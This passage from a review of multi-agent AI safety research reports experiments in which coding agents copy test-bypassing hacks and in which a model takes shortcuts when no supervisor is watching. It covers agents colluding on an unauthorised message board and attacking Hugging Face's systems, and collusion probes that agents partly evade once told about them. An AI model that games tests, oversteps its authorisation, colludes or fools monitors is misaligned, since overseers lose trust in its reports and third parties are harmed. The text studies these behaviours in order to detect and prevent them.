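| **Agent knows nothing about acceptance** | 6% | 64% |
| **Agent knows what the check accepts** | 44% | 96% |

Seeing a cheat without any information about acceptance raised the cheating rate by 58 percentage points, so agents don't need official approval to copy. The sentence about acceptance raised the rate by 38 points even though the agents had nothing to copy. Neither copying nor approval is therefore a sufficient explanation by itself. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways and the 44% figure comes from agents working alone.

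A team-mate's cheat might also suggest that cheating is allowed, even without a label, because it shows that others break the rule. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling the agents that the code came from a team-mate and had been accepted made no further difference. But this test may understate copying, because agents in another experiment copied cheats written by real agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters.

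Vaid compares the spread of cheating to people following the norms of a group, but the evidence for a specifically social effect is fairly weak. All 84 agents copied the accepted cheat when it appeared as a team-mate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Approval by the automatic check seems to matter more than who wrote the code.

Adding a note to the label that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same code from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic check had apparently rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. It is hard to explain this copying as a response to permission. The agents could run the visible tests themselves and find out that the method worked, regardless of the label.

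Of 84 agents, 81 copied when they had both the labels and the acceptance sentence, 74 still copied when they had only the sentence, and 68 when they had only the labels. The labels and the sentence give much the same information, so either one is often enough for an agent to copy.

A note stating that the test was faulty had a larger effect on some models. It cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents may have copied because they assumed that the test was correct and that matching it was part of the job, which would be a different reason from having been given permission or a method.

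Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for signs that the model treated cheating as permitted. The scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels averaged 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and most of the signal was present without the label.

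Taken together, the results suggest that a visible method is enough to make many agents cheat, and that acceptance persuades most of the rest.

### Warnings, new problems and larger networks

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the cheat was not labelled as accepted, a warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In an experiment that varied the label, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if it was labelled as accepted. When one of six team-mates used an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

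Honest agents' failures could also lead others to cheat. When agents saw that the honest code of six team-mates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of the agents with an empty record did.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the agent can still see the earlier conversation.

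Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents sent warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

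The cheat spread on only one of Vaid's two problems. In the networks working on the other problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, although the planted agent cheated there too. The results show that one cheat can spread widely, but they give little idea of how often it would.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. This would remove the false approval, but other agents could still copy a rejected cheat unless the system also removed it from the shared record. Vaid leaves open whether removing it would stop the spread.

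### Exploits that began in training

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started instead with agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They gave four open-weight models synthetic documents that described test environments and ways to bypass the tests, and that called bypassing them misconduct. They then trained the models on hard programming problems, rewarding them for passing tests that a program could bypass. All four models learned to bypass the tests.

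Two of the trained models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, served as *sources*. Other models, whose weights didn't change, saw examples of a source's code with a statement that it had passed the automated grader, and then solved a different problem. Hu and colleagues counted a hack only if the new code contained a known bypass, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. They inspected 400 of these cases by hand and confirmed them all.

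The table gives the rates when a model saw ten examples. The last column covers only cases where the model's first attempt failed. The model then saw the test results and had up to eight rounds to revise its code.

| Model | Hacks after seeing Qwen source's code | Hacks after seeing Gemma source's code | Hacks while revising failed work (Qwen source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
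| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Small models can therefore pass exploits to much stronger ones. The Qwen source's bypass spread more easily, perhaps because it looked like ordinary supporting code that a team might reuse. Sources given only the documents or only the reinforcement learning passed on almost nothing.

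A model may fail to copy an exploit because it won't use it, can't work out how to, or doesn't recognise it in that form, so a low rate of copying doesn't necessarily mean that the model is honest. Llama-3.3-70B almost never copied a bypass from code, but when the Qwen source wrote a plan in plain language and Llama implemented it, Llama hacked on 16% of problems in a single attempt. The rate rose to 41% when both models could revise their work after a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked on only 6% of problems after a single plan, far less often than it copied hacks from code.

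### When a hack grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a hack would persist after its source was gone. They arranged agents in chains where each agent saw passing code from the one before, so only the first agent saw the source's code. On the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually diluted the hacks. But on problems that a model usually failed to solve honestly, hacks persisted in several chains, and in one set of Gemini 3.1 Pro chains they became more common.

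To explain the difference, Hu and colleagues define a growth factor

R = kθ₁/u₀.

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that it produces a hack when exactly one example is a hack, and u₀ is the probability that it passes when none are hacks. The formula assumes that agents never hack unless they see a hack. When hacks are rare, their share of the passing code grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

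Suppose each agent sees five examples, copies a hack 15% of the time when one of them is a hack, and otherwise passes honestly half the time. Then R = 5 × 0.15/0.5 = 1.5. If 2% of the shared code is hacked, about one agent in ten sees a hack, so about 1.5% of attempts are copied hacks. About 50% of attempts pass honestly, so hacks make up about 3% of the passing code. If easier problems let agents pass honestly 90% of the time, R would be 0.83 and the share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%.

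An agent that programs better can spread fewer hacks than a weaker one, even if it is just as willing to copy them, because it more often writes honest code. But an R below 1 doesn't guarantee safety once hacks are common, since an agent that sees several at once may be more willing to copy them.

Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the hacked code included comments justifying the bypass, and below 1 when it did not. The comments became more common and more persuasive along the chains. This may be a form of selection, in which agents copy persuasive hacks more often. Qwen3-235B produced hacks 67% of the time after seeing five examples from the sixth agent in a chain, compared with 12% when the examples came from the original Gemma source.

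They also tested the formula by mixing extra correct solutions into the candidates for sharing. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading when about 53% of the candidates were extra solutions. Hacks became more common with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. The results are good support for the dilution effect, though they come from one model and three random seeds.

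### Routing work to the cheater, and reviewing its code

A hack can affect a team even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues asked an *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns tasks, to choose among four programming agents using their earlier code and pass records. Several models in this role chose the hacking programmer more often than they chose a clean version of the same model. Some did so even without information about the programmers' size or cost. The orchestrators could favor the hacker without cheating, because they relied on a pass rate that it had inflated. Assigning the hacker more work would also give the other agents more of its code to copy.

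In another test, one agent combined the work of four programmers into a final answer. When none of the three clean programmers had passed the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23% of cases with the Qwen source and 43% with the Gemma source. Hacks almost disappeared when at least one clean programmer had passed, which is again consistent with the idea that honest successes protect a team.

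Code review helped too. Asking programmers to check whether their own code solved the problem reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks. A separate reviewer blocked most of them. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they knew the code had passed the tests, even though the hacks had made those test results unreliable. When the team could revise rejected work, every reviewer reduced the number of hacks delivered. Several reduced it to almost zero, but even they rejected some genuine solutions.

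Rejecting honest code wastes work and can also help hacks spread. In a simplified model of review, R is multiplied by the share of hacks that the reviewer accepts and divided by the share of honest passing code that it accepts. Suppose R is 3.4 and the reviewer accepts 20% of hacks and 80% of honest code. R then falls to 3.4 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.85, which is below 1, so rare hacks die out. If the reviewer accepts only 50% of honest code, R is 1.36 and rare hacks grow, even though the reviewer still rejects 80% of hacks.

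### Why the two papers rank models differently

In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheats readily, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Hu and colleagues' main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never copied hacks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. The papers tested different versions, so these results don't contradict each other. Claude Opus 5 copied the Qwen source far less than Claude Opus 4.7, so newer Claude models may have improved, though two versions are too few to establish a trend.

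The instructions also differed. Vaid explicitly prohibited bypassing the tests and gave agents an approved way to stop. Hu and colleagues asked the models that saw the sources' code to solve the task and told them how the tests would run, but did not prohibit bypassing the tests. A model that follows explicit rules closely could therefore do well in Vaid's experiments and badly in theirs.

The studies also differ in that Vaid's agents couldn't pass honestly, whereas those in the other study could if they were good enough programmers. This might partly explain GPT-5.5's low hacking rate, since it produced hacks in 25% of the cases in which it had failed at first and could try again. Vaid argues that Claude Opus 5.5 did not abstain merely because cheating was too difficult, since it consistently identified and reported the faulty test. Neither paper supports a general ranking of companies.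 Testing the same models with and without the explicit rule would be more informative.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they came to work together. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

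The agents used the board to ask for help, share discoveries and divide up work. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

Many of the agents were given impossible tasks, as in Vaid's experiments, but here by accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches as they worked longer.

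The agents had soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI calls agents' searches for solutions online a primary driver. It also says that, days after finding the answers, many agents continued the attack because of their beliefs about the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

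OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to fool, so their extra work did not improve their scores. The attack was therefore, strictly speaking, only attempted specification gaming. The agents could have exploited the test successfully by submitting the answers they already had.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but reasoned that it would help the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions one agent that refused after deciding that another agent's activity was malicious.

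OpenAI says one of four patterns behind the incident was that agents adopted other agents' goals. In one of its examples, an agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Recruiters had looked for agents with little time or computing budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. An agent in that position would give up little by helping, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it valued the others' success. The next section considers this difficulty more generally.

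The incident can't show how much the board itself caused, because nobody randomly chose which agents saw it. Agents with similar impossible tasks might have tried similar things without it. METR did find that the group achieved some things a single agent probably couldn't have, partly because some agents took risks to obtain information for others.

OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It says that training reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. The agents may therefore have both learned this behaviour from reward, as in Hu and colleagues' sources, and copied it from other agents' messages, as in Vaid's experiments.

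OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the agents' training, and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators used AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts and describe these agents as often unreliable, so the finer counts are approximate.

OpenAI had seen signs of the problem earlier. Agents had begun leaving messages for each other during training in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff investigated an alert on 27 June, traced it to agents using a message board, and let the evaluation continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that hosted the board after an outage, which also erased the messages. By 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks had created a new message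 board.

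## Telling prosocial learning from reward manipulation

*Prosocial learning* means learning a policy that gives weight to other agents' outcomes and continues to do so when this isn't rewarded. If training always rewards cooperation, an agent that has learned such a policy behaves the same way as one that values only the reward, so its behavior in training can't show which kind of agent it is.

Suppose clearing an aisle lowers a warehouse robot's reward by 1, raises a second robot's reward by 4 and earns the first robot a payment of 3. If the first robot counts the payment but not its partner's gain, it values clearing the aisle at 3 − 1 = 2. If it is prosocial, ignoring the payment and giving its partner's gain a weight of 1/2, it values clearing the aisle at (4 × 1/2) − 1 = 1. If it clears aisles out of habit, it responds to neither the payment nor its partner's gain.

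| Situation | Payment-seeker | Prosocial robot | Habitual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, and helps the partner | Clears (2) | Clears (1) | Clears |
| Unpaid, but helps the partner | Stops (−1) | Clears (1) | Clears |
| Paid, but doesn't help the partner | Clears (2) | Stops (−1) | Clears |
| Unpaid, and doesn't help the partner | Stops (−1) | Stops (−1) | Clears |

A designer who sees only the situation in the top row can't tell the three robots apart. Withdrawing the payment identifies the robot that seeks payment, but identifying the one that acts from habit requires a situation in which clearing the aisle doesn't help the partner. A real agent may respond to both the payment and the partner's gain, and it still counts as prosocial if it helps when nobody pays it.

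### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many rewards can explain any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with anything an agent does.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward function different kinds of data leave. It treats the data as a function f of the reward function R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two reward functions produce exactly the same data, so collecting more of it won't distinguish them. For example, someone watching an agent that follows the best policy can't tell whether its reward included a potential-based shaping bonus.

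Ambiguity between two rewards is harmless if they recommend the same policies in every environment. The rewards of a robot that clears a warehouse aisle for payment and one that clears it to help others agree only while clearing the aisle is both paid and helpful. Skalse and colleagues formalize this difference using f(R), the data from which the designer infers the reward, and g(R), what the designer wants to work out from the reward, such as the best policy in a new warehouse. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The designer therefore needs to know the robot's motive if the new warehouse will pay for only some cleared aisles, but not if it will pay for all of them.

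Data from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity, so a designer can test the robot on the tasks in the other rows of the table. But an observer also has to assume something about how well the agent plans. A robot that leaves an aisle blocked may be indifferent to its partner, or it may not have noticed that the partner was stuck.

### What "genuine" cooperation could mean

Someone who asks whether an agent's cooperation is genuine may want to know about its behaviour, its priorities or its internal workings.

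On a behavioural reading, cooperation is genuine if it stays stable when conditions change, especially when the reward for cooperating is removed. Designers can test this without a theory of the agent's internal workings, and stable cooperation is usually what they need. Deciding which conditions count is difficult. An agent that stops helping a partner that exploits it hasn't shown that its earlier help was fake. Behaviour in one condition may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Vaid's programming agents, for example, rarely cheated alone but usually did after seeing that a team-mate's cheat had been accepted.

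On another reading, an agent cooperates genuinely if it gives others' rewards some positive weight. Cooperation is then a matter of degree, and the weight can be used to predict how the agent will handle new trade-offs. If an agent gives up 1 to bring its partner 4 but won't give up 3 for the same benefit, the weight is between 1/4 and 3/4. This estimate assumes that the agent trades off outcomes consistently, which may not be true of a neural network.

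A third reading concerns the *mechanism*, namely whether the agent's internal computation represents the partner's outcome and uses it to choose actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to care about this in its analysis of "internally-represented goals", which include both explicitly learned reward models and less explicit representations that do the same job. If an agent fails because it predicts the effects of its actions badly, better predictions will probably help, but if it plans towards the wrong goal, they can make it more effective at pursuing that goal. Further training could therefore reduce one robot's neglect of its partner and worsen another's, even if both robots initially behave the same way.

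Some researchers avoid claims about inner motives. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs the corresponding task well there. The definition doesn't require an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to collusion. It rejects an earlier definition that depended on whether the colluders benefit, because it isn't clear that language models have consistent preferences and because operators care about the harm either way.

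The argument that only dispositions matter is about more than past behaviour, because a disposition includes what an agent would do in situations that never arise. If two agents would act alike in every possible situation, and would keep doing so after any further learning, a designer could never gain or lose by having one instead of the other. Nobody can test every situation, though, so knowing the mechanism would help to predict behaviour in the untested ones. A defender can accept this objection, because it makes the mechanism important as evidence about dispositions. That reply seems right for someone choosing a warehouse robot. The practical disagreement is then about how well anyone can currently predict behaviour from a model's internals.

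### Building in concern for others

Designers can try to produce prosocial agents directly by changing the reward. The simplest method adds the other agents' rewards to the agent's own:

uᵢ = rᵢ + w Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a large enough weight w cooperates even with a partner that always defects, and gets 0 while the partner gets 5. The formula also includes the partner's measured reward, which may be a bad proxy for the intended goal. For example, an agent with this objective would gain by helping a team-mate farm shields in StarCraft.

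Hughes, Leibo and colleagues tried another approach in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). It draws on a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here α is the agent's dislike of having less than others (disadvantageous inequity) and β is its dislike of having more (advantageous inequity). In the same prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better when β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating yields −5α and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects. An agent with β above 0.4 therefore cooperates only with partners that cooperate, and an observer could easily mistake it for a payment-seeker.

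In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked having more than others found solutions in which two agents consistently removed large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high. This worked only if enough agents in the group shared this dislike. Agents that disliked having less than others could produce cooperation even in small numbers, because they punished defectors.

Another of the experiments makes these results harder to interpret as concern for fairness. Delaying the extra reward eliminated its benefit, so much of its value came from giving agents prompt feedback, as a shaping bonus does, about actions whose consequences would otherwise arrive much later.

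People's cooperation in Cleanup depends on whether others can recognise them. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, found that groups of people cooperated effectively when they could identify one another and track reputations, but failed to organise when they were anonymous. Artificial agents with a built-in motive to maintain a reputation showed the same difference. A simplified version of such a motive is

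uᵢ = rᵢ + Iρcᵢ,

where cᵢ is the agent's contribution, ρ is how much it values being seen to contribute, and I is 1 if others can identify it and 0 if they can't. Suppose that each unit of cleaning costs an agent 1 and returns 0.4 to every member of a group of five. The group gains 2, but the cleaner loses 0.6. With ρ = 0.8, cleaning is worth 0.2 to an identifiable agent and −0.6 to an anonymous one.

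An agent with this motive cooperates conditionally by design, but the human results don't show that people clean only for their reputation. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both people and artificial agents solved the problem by taking turns. Turn-taking is harder when nobody can tell who has had a turn, so anonymity could reduce cooperation even among people who would gladly do their share.

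All three formulas change the agent's training signal, but the agent may learn something other than what that signal was meant to teach. The extra term is gone after training, and the policy that remains may respond to other agents' outcomes or to some cue that happened to accompany them during training.

### Removing the payment

The most direct test is to remove the incentives and see whether cooperation continues. A policy that is no longer learning may keep cooperating only because it can't observe that the incentives are gone, as the earlier experiments with learned incentives suggest. But agents can also keep cooperating when they can observe the loss of reward.

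Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared the environment with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did worse than if it had done nothing, collecting repeated penalties even though its observations included its past rewards.

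The reward was specified correctly, so this is goal misgeneralisation, not specification gaming. It also shows why unrewarded cooperation isn't enough to establish concern for a partner. The agent kept following its guide to its own great detriment, but this helped nobody, so it behaved like the habitual robot in the table.

The paper that introduced this agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that it even repeated a wrong path after the guide had left. The agent could have memorised either the path or the order of the spheres. The paper suggests moving the spheres when the guide disappears while keeping their order the same. Only an agent that had learned the order would adapt. A test for concern could similarly change what helps the partner and check whether the agent changes its behaviour to match.

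More varied training can prevent some of these habits. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collected apples and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the time without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples.

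This remedy is harder to apply when agents are rewarded for cooperating. If a designer includes training rounds without this reward and the agent can recognise them, it learns to stop cooperating in those rounds. The designer can't fix this by rewarding cooperation there, because the rounds would no longer be unrewarded. Unrewarded rounds can be used in a test, but only if the agent doesn't learn from them.

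Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran a related test on language models playing alone. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In one, Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for crossing the tile only if one is. The designer's hidden score includes this penalty either way.

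*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for a version with a supervisor in half the episodes. The shortcut earns 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one, and the safe route earns 41. Three simple policies then have these averages:

| Policy | Score the agent sees | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe route | 41 | 41 | 0 |
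| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 | 15 |

The gap between the visible and hidden scores doesn't show whether an agent ignores the supervisor or waits for the supervisor to leave. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one, a gap of about 15. Çağatan and Zhao report that it and the other three models they tested preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, which fits the models' low visible scores. The prompts didn't say that the tile was forbidden, so the models may not have known.

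Reinforcement learning may have changed this in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model the researchers trained. It reached about 40 on the visible score and about 25 on the hidden one, whereas a policy that always took the shortcut couldn't average more than 32 on the visible score. If the scoring in the table applies, the model must have taken the safe route in roughly two thirds or more of the supervised episodes and the shortcut in nearly all the unsupervised ones, which is reward-conditional behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao don't draw this conclusion, and the figures are approximate and come from an unfinished run. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 on the visible score and 10 on the hidden one, which looks more like always taking the shortcut.

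Good scores can also mislead. Another environment tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on safety because it walked straight onto the tile. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect, and after a shutdown it concluded it had picked the item up. It had no settled attitude to being shut down, and a clearer label on the tile might have changed its behaviour.

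### Swapping the partners

Swapping an agent's partners reveals the handshakes described earlier, and DeepMind's Melting Pot makes such swaps a standard test. In the method described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), researchers train agents in an environment however they like, then test them in the same environment with unfamiliar partners. The agents can't learn during the test. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the unfamiliar partners usually play alongside some familiar ones. *marl-jax* (2023) reports that the second version has 50 environments and over 256 test scenarios. An agent is therefore unlikely to do well in all of them by relying on a handshake it shares with its training partners.

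Testing an agent with new partners is less useful for identifying its motives, because the environment stays the same. An agent that has learned when cooperation increases its own reward can still use that knowledge. New partners also change how much reward each action brings. In a Cleanup group whose other members always clean, the river is already clean, so a prosocial agent and a selfish one may both spend their time eating apples. If the other members never clean, even a selfish agent may clean, because otherwise it would have nothing to eat.

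A poor score with a new partner is also ambiguous. In Hanabi, agents with incompatible conventions scored close to zero together even though they had been trained to maximize a shared score. To infer an agent's learned objective from a partner swap, researchers would need to know that the agent could have cooperated with the new partner and that doing so would have reduced its own reward.

### Hiding the signal

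A designer can also remove the cues an agent could use to detect when cooperation is rewarded, as in the audit example and in mixed-play. This may be enough if the designer only wants cooperation. But removing them makes the agent's motive harder to discover, because an agent that cooperates only for the reward has a reason to cooperate in every round if it can't tell which rounds are rewarded.

Suppose that a prosocial agent cooperates in 95% of trials. A payment-seeker cooperates in 90% of the trials that it takes to be paid and in 10% of those it recognises as unpaid. A researcher who starts with even odds watches an agent cooperate ten times in a row. The odds that it is prosocial are then

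(0.95/c)¹⁰ to 1,

where c is the payment-seeker's chance of cooperating in each trial.

| How a payment-seeker would see the ten trials | Probability that the agent is prosocial |
|---|---|
| All unpaid | Above 99.99% |
| All paid | 63% |
| Each trial equally likely to look paid or unpaid, independently | 99.8% |
| Equally likely to see all ten as paid or all ten as unpaid | 77% |

If a payment-seeking agent would recognise the trials as unpaid, ten cooperative trials in a row give odds of about six billion to one that the tested agent is prosocial. If a payment-seeking agent would think the trials were paid, ten are very weak evidence, and it would take 55 in a row to reach a 95% probability.

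The last two rows show why repeating the same test is inefficient. Ten trials in the same room, with the same prompt, may share a detail that reveals the test. If the agent notices that detail once, it can behave well in all ten. Reaching 95% would then take 42 trials, compared with five if each trial gave the agent an independent chance to be mistaken. Researchers can learn more from a few different unrewarded situations than from many copies of one.

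A refusal is often more informative than cooperation. If the agent fails to cooperate in one trial that a payment-seeker would recognise as unpaid, the probability that it is prosocial falls from 50% to about 5%. But this calculation assumes that the agent is either prosocial or a payment-seeker. A habitual cooperator would pass all of these tests, and a clumsy prosocial agent might fail them.

The trials are useful only if the payment-seeker believes that they are unpaid. This is difficult to ensure with language models, which Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 often recognise when researchers are evaluating them. Çağatan and Zhao left the objectives and safety rules out of their prompts partly so that models wouldn't recognise the well-known environments and recite the safe behaviour. Models can also be wrong about how they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face incident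 acted on the false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. An agent may therefore believe that a trial is paid when its designer considers it unpaid, and the designer may then credit the agent with a motive it doesn't have.

### Reading the model's internals

If behaviour is ambiguous, a model's internal activity might reveal more. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Nobody seems to have built a probe for prosocial motives in teams, but researchers have built probes for collusion, where the same difficulties arise.

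Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four language-model agents. In half the runs, two agents were told to steer a vote secretly and were given a private channel to plan it. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 1.00 on committees, and the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one agent secretly signalled the card count to another through table talk. Detection was weaker on other tasks, such as one involving sabotage of a code review. On that task, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusive runs at a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of honest ones.

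Every colluder in these runs had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had, so the probe could have learned to detect the instruction rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided not to follow it. These agents refused to collude. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell them from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46.

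Mohsin and Rahman next trained a probe with the refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so the probe had relied mostly on the prompt. Part of the fall could be due to the unfamiliar input, since the probe hadn't been trained on messages without their instructions. In another check, the probe flagged 59% of the runs where agents received the instruction but didn't act on it.

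A fairer test of motive is to give every agent the same prompt and let each one decide. Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the scheme and said that joining was their own decision. They then trained a new probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. It reached 0.98 on unseen scenarios, and 0.73 on colluders and refusers from the earlier experiment after the researchers removed the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, and training on more agents that had joined didn't improve it. Its worst false alarms involved agents that coordinated honestly in private, so it may partly detect agreement of any kind.

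The researchers also tried to put the goal into the model itself by fine-tuning some agents on colluders' replies with the instruction removed. These agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time without being prompted to, while untuned agents and agents tuned on honest replies never did. Probes trained only on instructed agents still detected the fine-tuned colluders, with AUROCs of 0.995 for the probe that mostly detected instructions and 0.93 for the one trained on free decisions. At its original threshold, however, the probe trained on decisions flagged only 14% of the runs with these agents. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something like a learned goal, but it isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuning could have left other traces, such as a change in tone.

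Erasing the probe's direction while the agents were writing reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect, so the model uses the probe's direction when it colludes. But adding that direction to agents that had refused to collude didn't make them join, so other factors must also affect the decision.

Collusion that nobody asked for is harder to detect. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to the test in which agents approve each other's work without the required log. Three of their five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. On other runs of this test, Mohsin and Rahman's probe also scored 0.50, while a simple word count reached 0.89 because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. The probes' failures are hard to interpret because the agents may have been acting independently, in which case there was no collusion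 to detect.

Knowing about a probe can also help agents avoid it. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. They didn't test agents trained to evade the probe.

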